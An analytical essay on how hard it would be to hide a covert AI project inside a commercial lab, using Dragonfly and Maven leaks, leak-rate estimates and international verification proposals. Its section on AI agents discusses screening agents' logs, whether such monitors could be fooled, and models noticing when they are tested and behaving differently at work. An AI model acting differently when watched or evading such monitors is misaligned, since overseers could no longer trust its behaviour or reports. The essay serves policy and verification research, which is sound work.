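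The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, after more than 18 months of secrecy, based on information from an anonymous source. Google responded by cutting off access to the project's documents, according to *Googlers bristle at censoring search for China* (2018). Members of the privacy team then complained that managers had hidden from them a data system Dragonfly's engineers were using. Google shut the system down, which effectively ended work on Dragonfly, two sources told The Intercept (2018). In mid-December a manager told the engineers that they would move to other projects (The Intercept, 2019). An executive confirmed to a Senate committee in July 2019 that Google had terminated Dragonfly (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*).

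Dragonfly provides another estimate of the leak rate that Grimes calculated from three government scandals. If 300 people knew for 18 months, and the chance of exposure had reached one half by then, each person's chance of leaking in a year would be about 1,500 in a million. That is six times the rate at the FBI laboratory and almost 400 times the rate at the NSA, though the NSA rate is lower partly because it also counts people who did not know the secret. At the Dragonfly rate, 500 people who knew a secret would have an even chance of exposing it within a year, and 50 people would reach an even chance in about nine years. One case is not enough to establish the rate, and many of Google's engineers strongly disliked this particular secret.

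### Military work since 2018

Google removed its pledge on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI in a blog post he co-wrote. In March 2026 the company supplied the Pentagon's three million personnel with AI agents for unclassified work and was discussing classified use.

In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google still agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the military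 and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

Newspapers had reported the agreement, but a researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues still did not know about it. Management had never clearly announced it, and an internal memo on military partnerships did not mention it. In 2018, news of Maven had spread through a mailing list. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A company can therefore keep much of its staff uninformed about a military customer, even when the contract is not secret, by saying little and making it harder for employees to talk to one another.

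Staff also have less power than in 2018. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and several competitors had already accepted the terms. About a thousand people eventually signed the letter, but by early May Google had not changed its position.

### How AI laboratories restrict information

Frontier AI laboratories already limit what their staff know, to protect secrets from competitors and spies. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "information tenting" to limit access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. An employee at such a company who is excluded from a project has little reason to suspect that it is anything worse than an unreleased product.

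In 2026 the laboratories restricted a subject for national security reasons. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. "The secret held for months," writes VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, asked the companies to pause. According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times reported that the agency also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to a small team coordinating with it.

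At the end of November, the news site The Information obtained a message in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography (*OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the research to a strict "need to know" basis rather than ending it altogether.

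On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of this in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The statement did not mention a pause, but two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the agency's request, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)).

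The companies reported the weaknesses to their own government and eventually told the public, so they were not running a covert project. Still, the episode shows that an intelligence agency and several commercial laboratories can quietly close off a subject while the laboratories carry on as normal. On the day The Information's story appeared, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a different kind of cryptography, with results from unreleased models. A reader could easily have assumed that cryptography research there was going ahead as usual.

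Chen's message also shows a problem that Biopreparat's managers did not have. An AI researcher with access to a powerful internal model might find a weakness in encryption just by asking about it, whereas a Soviet technician could not discover a secret result by accident with the equipment on his own bench. Managers have to warn researchers away from the subject, but researchers can infer from the warning that the subject is important. In this case, the warning also reached a reporter.

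The agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters notes that the companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the research to Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own past work. If a laboratory imposed such a rule, the people it excluded would at least know that something was being withheld from them.

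### What an ordinary researcher can see

A covert AI project might hide any of three things from its staff. They might not know that it is building a forbidden capability, such as a model more powerful than an agreement allows, or that its customer is a state. Or they might know the customer but not what the model will ultimately be used for. The table gives a rough judgement of what different kinds of information would reveal about each secret.

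| What a researcher may see | Forbidden capability | Hidden state customer | Hidden final use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sometimes, if it teaches a banned skill | Yes, if only a government could have supplied it | Only if it is specialized |
| Code | Partly, through the scale it is written for | Sometimes, through unusual security features | Rarely |
| Evaluation targets | Yes, very directly | Rarely | Yes, if the tests resemble the real task |
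| Size of training runs | Yes, approximately | No | No |
| Customer records | No | Yes, unless an intermediary signs the contract | Seldom in any detail |
| Release plans | Yes, if the best model never comes out | Sometimes, if one client gets a separate version | Rarely |

A forbidden capability is the hardest of these to hide. Many people help to build and test a large model, and they know roughly how big it is and how well it performs. If an agreement set a public limit, they could compare their own work with it. Researchers testing models found the weaknesses in cryptography. A manager can tell most staff not to run certain tests, as Chen did, and leave those to a few trusted people. But that would hide only a particular skill, and staff would still see how large the model was and how it performed on everything else.

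Managers can hide a customer more easily, because few researchers read contracts, and an intermediary can help, as Google's use of ECS Federal shows. Technical requirements may still reveal the customer. In early 2018 a group of influential Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts (Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018)). The engineers may have recognized the purpose themselves or heard it from managers, but an experienced engineer asked for software that can run on an isolated network would wonder who wants it.

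A company can hide both the customer and the final use much more easily when one general model serves civilians and soldiers. Maven's software had a narrow job, and anyone who saw the drone footage could guess what it was for. A researcher who improves Gemini's ability to follow long instructions is improving it for every user at once. The work, the data and the tests would look the same if the military were not a customer. Managers would not need to invent a civilian purpose, because the model has a real one, and civilian customers cover much of the cost. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

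A company may not know how its model is used on a classified network. Such a network has no connection to the company's own systems, so Google cannot see what anyone asks the model or does with the answers. The employees' letter warned that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." In the South African front companies, someone in management usually knew more than the scientists did. At an AI laboratory, the executives could know as little as their staff, and in that case an inspector who interviewed everyone there would learn nothing about how the model was used.

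Staff who work on a general model can still learn something about its use, because customers often want changes. A lawyer who studied Google's contract told Nolan that the company must remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. An engineer asked to remove one would learn which refusals the customer objected to, which could reveal a good deal about the intended use. Someone looking for a hidden use might therefore learn more by interviewing the people who adapt models for particular customers than the much larger number who train them.

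### Would AI staff speak out?

Employees of AI companies criticize their industry in public far more than the staff of most secret programmes could. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

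These protests show that many staff care about the risks and will give something up to say so. They are weaker evidence that someone would reveal a hidden project. The letter and the resignations were about the speed of AI development and companies' conduct, which people can discuss without disclosing anything confidential. During the same months, people at the same companies knew about the cryptography findings and kept quiet until the government was nearly ready to announce them. Most of them probably agreed that early publication would help attackers. Pakistan's scientists kept their secret for a similar reason.

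Staff who speak out about something confidential can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. The company told CBS News only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Whatever they shared, other employees have now seen that OpenAI investigates such disclosures and dismisses people for them. A third of those who signed the Google letter in April asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

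Owning shares in a company can keep people quiet even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report. Confidentiality agreements remain normal in the industry, and a researcher whose savings are mostly in one company's shares has a reason to protect its reputation even without a contract. Whistleblower laws may help some current and former employees, depending on what they disclose and to whom.

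Such pressures did not keep Dragonfly secret. Three current employees described the project to The Intercept even though managers had told some of the team that they would be dismissed for talking. All four of The Intercept's sources thought executives had tried to weaken the privacy review, so they had a specific grievance as well as a general objection. A covert AI project would also risk leaks if hundreds of its staff knew its purpose and thought it wrong.

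Even people who object may not speak out until someone else has. Zunger left Google for another job in 2017 and later said he would probably have resigned in protest if he had not received the offer. He went on the record only in November 2018, three months after the leak. For more than a year, outsiders would have seen only an experienced engineer moving to a start-up.

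## Proposals for detecting covert AI work: could open hiring escape them?

No international agreement limits how capable AI models may become, so inspectors have never had to check a commercial laboratory for violations of such a limit. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to do this, some by tracking the chips that advanced AI needs and others by relying on the people who build it. A covert project that hired openly inside a real AI company would look normal under some of these methods, but it would also be where inspectors watch most closely.

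### The Institute's draft treaty

One detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades.

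Under the draft, nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that several models had passed by 2025. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the limit.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Counting chips cannot enforce this ban, so the draft provides for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and track where they work. It would also station outside inspectors, called embedded auditors, permanently inside selected companies, such as those that used to do AI research.

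Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six well-known models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then nearly doubled that to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that don't publish credits. They think the people critical to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. Their main evidence is an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

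Both numbers are rough. Luan was describing whom he would trust, and a government in a hurry might trust many more people. But even 5,000 is only a little more than half the number of scientists and engineers at Biopreparat. AI researchers are also easy to identify because their names appear on papers and model reports.

### Why the secret would be hard to keep

Inspectors with a list of a few hundred names can find out where each person works, ask what they are doing and notice if several can no longer be found. The rest of the workforce is harder to follow but also useful to inspectors, because a large model needs many contributors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 names on the report for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many data-centre workers and suppliers.

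Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three monitor the chips, using built-in security features, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Each layer might catch a violation by itself. The layers also strengthen one another, because a state trying to defeat the technical checks would need help from engineers, and any of them could report it.

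The number of people who know something depends on the violation. This table is a shortened version of the analysis by Baker and colleagues.

| Violation | Who would probably know something |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared AI project | Researchers and engineers on the project; the managers and officials who ordered the deception; anyone who helped to fool the technical checks |
| Secret use of a known data centre | All of these, plus the centre's managers and researchers whose permitted work the company altered to hide the project |
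| A hidden data centre | All of these, plus builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and power, and people in finance, purchasing and legal departments |

Employees could help expose a violation without knowing about it. Inspectors could show researchers the company's confidential statements about their own work and ask whether they were accurate. A researcher who had spent the spring training a new model on certain chips would notice if the company had reported using those chips to answer customers' questions during that time.

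This is a good answer to compartmentalization, because inspectors who have the company's full account can compare it with what an employee tells them, which the employee cannot do. Managers who coached their staff beforehand, as Biopreparat's did, would risk alerting the people they wanted to keep unaware.

### Why a real AI company makes good cover

A declared commercial laboratory already has the experts, the chips and a reason to hire, so it could truthfully advertise for an engineer to train large models. The recruit would join a known company, work alongside people on permitted projects and appear in every employment record as expected. If a government instead moved two hundred leading researchers to a secret site, their former colleagues would wonder where they had gone.

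Tracking where researchers work therefore does little against this kind of cover. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a more general difficulty. A government can credibly account for what one team is doing, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Even an honest laboratory with a thousand researchers would struggle to show that none of them was working on something forbidden, so inspectors could not treat a lack of proof as a sign of guilt.

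Whether open hiring would raise suspicion depends largely on what the agreement bans. Under the Institute's draft treaty, a company such as OpenAI could continue to sell access to its existing models but could not do research to improve on them. If it kept recruiting people to invent new training methods, an inspector would have an obvious reason to ask why. The company might have a good answer, because the treaty allows smaller training runs under supervision and encourages research on uses such as medicine.

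A milder agreement might only require companies to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. Baker and colleagues use a rule of this kind as an example. Under such a rule, companies would continue frontier research and hire for it as they do today, so no one could tell from their job ads whether they were complying. Open hiring is therefore much better cover under a limited agreement than under a complete halt.

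The drawback of this cover is that a declared laboratory would be among the first places auditors visited, and its chips would be under observation from the start. Biopreparat, by contrast, had no foreign inspectors until 1991.

### What inspectors would learn inside the company

**Chip records** would show how many chips a company owned and where they were. They would be most useful for finding hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. A large AI company routinely buys thousands of chips, and the records would confirm how much computing power it had without showing what it was for.

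**Checks on chip use** would come closer to revealing what the work is for. Inspectors could measure how much power a data centre draws, or rerun part of a declared job to check the declared result. Because the number of chips is known, each hour of chip use that inspectors account for leaves less time for secret work. A large forbidden training run would be very hard to fit into the remaining hours.

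Research is harder to detect than training because much of it needs little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an earlier estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two well-known models. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project's researchers would eventually want to test theirs at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs for methods that nobody had declared or published.

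Most of this technology is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They designed their proposals to work even if developers learn to spread training across many small sites and need far fewer chips than they do now. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to rely more on what people tell them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

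**Interviews** would probably include someone who knew the secret. If 60 of a company's 2,000 technical staff know about a covert project, inspectors who interview 50 staff at random have about a 79 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. That person may lie. Harack and colleagues expect a determined state to tell only loyal people the secret and to keep them away from the interviewers. Inspectors should therefore choose the interviewees themselves, and might learn more by comparing the honest answers of many unwitting employees than by hoping for a confession.

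**Embedded auditors** would see what a visitor misses. Biopreparat's managers could clean their laboratories for a tour, but they could hardly have done that every day. An auditor who stayed at an AI company for a year could learn which teams never released anything, whose results went to people outside the company, and whether new employees did the jobs they had applied for. The American nuclear regulator has used a similar approach since 1978, keeping full-time inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

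A nuclear plant does roughly the same thing every day, whereas an AI laboratory constantly changes its research. A few auditors could not read all its code. Scher suggests using AI to screen code, experiment records and research documents and report only possible violations to the auditors, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then need to be sure that the AI had received all the relevant material and that nobody had found a way to fool it.

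Some other checks would be inexpensive but weak. Scher describes one that would require at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that the company is doing no forbidden research. He concedes that this would not stop a highly competent adversary. In a cover organization, employees who didn't know about the covert work would sign in good faith, so their signatures would be very little evidence that the company was complying.

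**Protected reporting** would let frightened employees speak. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards might help too. The SEC, the American financial regulator, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

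Harack and colleagues doubt that this would work against a state that cared enough about its secret. The state could threaten an employee's family, or leave the people who knew most out of the programme. They conclude that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects.

A covert project inside a commercial laboratory would fall somewhere between these. The few people who knew about it might be as loyal and well guarded as the staff of a military site. But the other staff would have answered advertisements, might come from many countries, and could leave for a competitor. If the state tried to vet and control all of them, the company would no longer look like an ordinary employer. The Oxford objection is therefore much weaker for these staff than for the informed group, because they might report something strange without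 knowing what it meant.

Even if a report reached the inspectors, they would need permission to follow it up. The Institute's treaty would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

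### Sixty people for five years

The leak formula gives a rough idea of how long the informed group might keep its secret. Suppose that 300 people at Google kept Dragonfly quiet for a year and a half before one leak exposed it. That is one leak in 450 person-years, or about 0.0022 per person per year. Over five years, 60 informed people would make up 300 person-years, and the expected number of leaks would be 0.67. The chance of exposure is then:

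1 − exp(−0.67) ≈ 0.49

The figure would be 37 per cent at the lower rate calculated earlier for Dragonfly, which assumed only an even chance of exposure by the time of the leak.

Even the lower figure may be too high, since Dragonfly is in the calculation only because it leaked. If Google had run two other projects of the same size that stayed secret for just as long, the true rate would be a third of 0.0022, and the 60 people would have a 20 per cent chance of exposure.

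One leak is also very little evidence. Even if Dragonfly were a typical secret, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of exposure would run from about 2 to 91 per cent.

Google's managers needed several hundred engineers for Dragonfly and could not choose them all for loyalty, while the head of a covert project could carefully pick 60 people. On the other hand, Dragonfly's engineers had no protected office to visit and no offer of a reward or asylum. Some AI researchers would also think it much worse to break a treaty on superintelligence than to build a censored search engine.

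The calculation leaves out anything that the unwitting staff or the technical checks might reveal. It is best taken as a reason not to be confident either way, because 60 people could plausibly keep the secret for five years or just as plausibly fail.

### When AI agents do the research

All these estimates assume that people do the work. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, and they wanted their treaty in place before that changed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

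A covert project may therefore need to hire and deceive far fewer people. If AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, reduced the number of people who know about the covert work from 60 to 10, the project's chance of exposure over five years would fall from 49 to about 11 per cent at the same leak rate. Inspectors who interviewed 50 of the company's 2,000 technical staff would have only a 22 per cent chance of meeting any of the 10. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, a project will need only compute.

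Baker and colleagues expect that companies would still need leaders, people to build and maintain data centres, and probably some staff to supervise the AI. But the best-informed researchers, like those who exposed Biopreparat, might be gone.

Biopreparat needed a civilian identity partly to recruit thousands of scientists. A project run mostly by AI agents would need a civilian explanation for its chips more than for its staff, and a company with millions of customers already has a reason to own many chips. Open hiring would then be less important to the project and less useful to anyone trying to find it.

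AI agents may also leave better evidence than people. Two scientists can settle something in a corridor without leaving a record, but an agent's instructions, code and results pass through computers that can record them. These logs might show who assigned a task, what they wanted and where the results went. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems would meet fewer legal and moral objections than the same monitoring of people.

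He proposes that software screen everything a company's models read and write for signs of forbidden research. The main difficulty is the one Harack and colleagues describe for monitoring people with AI, that handing over information is easy but proving that nothing is missing is hard. An inspector could compare the logs with the total work of the company's declared chips and ask about any gap. But that would not reveal what agents were doing on chips the inspector did not know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

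A log might also contain no obvious sign of the purpose. An agent given one narrow problem has no more information about the wider project than Lucia Steenkamp had about Delta G. It also doesn't hear office gossip or take memories to another employer. But if the company kept full records, inspectors could compare thousands of narrow tasks and work out their overall purpose, which nobody could have done with the private thoughts of Delta G's chemists.

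AI agents could also report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and to try to alert inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a similar idea, an agreed rule that models will not help to break treaties. Inspectors could rerun part of a model's training to check that the developer had applied the rule.

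Someone at the company could remove this behaviour, but that person would then know about the violation and could report it. A bigger problem is that an agent might mistake permitted research for the forbidden kind, or fail to recognize a violation that came to it in pieces. Scher also warns that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test would not guarantee the same behaviour at work. An agent's report would be a reason to check the logs, but inspectors would be unwise to accuse a government based on it alone.

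### Whistleblower law

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup still listed it there in July 2026.

The bill would protect employees who report through approved channels inside or outside the company. AIWI (2026), an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to strengthen it by stopping employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports and by letting courts act against retaliation before a case is over. AIWI also wants it to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and immediate. The Google employees who exposed Dragonfly went to a reporter, so this last change would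 matter to anyone who followed their example.

Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the way California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

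These measures suit an employee who knows that a company is breaking a law or creating a serious danger. They are less suited to an unwitting employee who has noticed only that a team never publishes or that a stranger collects its results. That employee may not be able to name any violation, and may reasonably wonder whether the law applies.

A national law also might not protect an employee if the government itself were behind the project, because the employee would be asking for help from the state whose secret he or she had revealed. To address this, the Institute's proposed treaty would cancel any contract that forbids such reports and offer asylum abroad. But no country has made that promise, and an employee would have to trust it before reporting anything.

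### Evaluators inside laboratories

American politicians have begun to propose something close to embedded auditors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for evaluators inside laboratories in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

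Other proposals rely on visits or documents. The Obernolte draft provides for audits by independent organizations. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

None of the bills has become law, and their contents are still changing. Three members of Congress published an outline of another bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies are trying to influence the legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

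Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work for the American government and check whether companies' models were safe. They might well discover a project that a company was hiding from Washington. But if Washington had ordered the project, they would be reporting to the government that wanted it kept secret, and China would have no reason to accept their word. The Institute's treaty deals with this by having both the United States and China supply auditors, so at least one auditor would have no loyalty to the state hiding the project.

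American evaluators could still make later international inspections easier by learning which records a laboratory keeps, how much of its code an outsider can understand, and how many people it takes to follow the work of a thousand researchers and their AI agents. Nobody has yet tried this for long enough to answer these questions.
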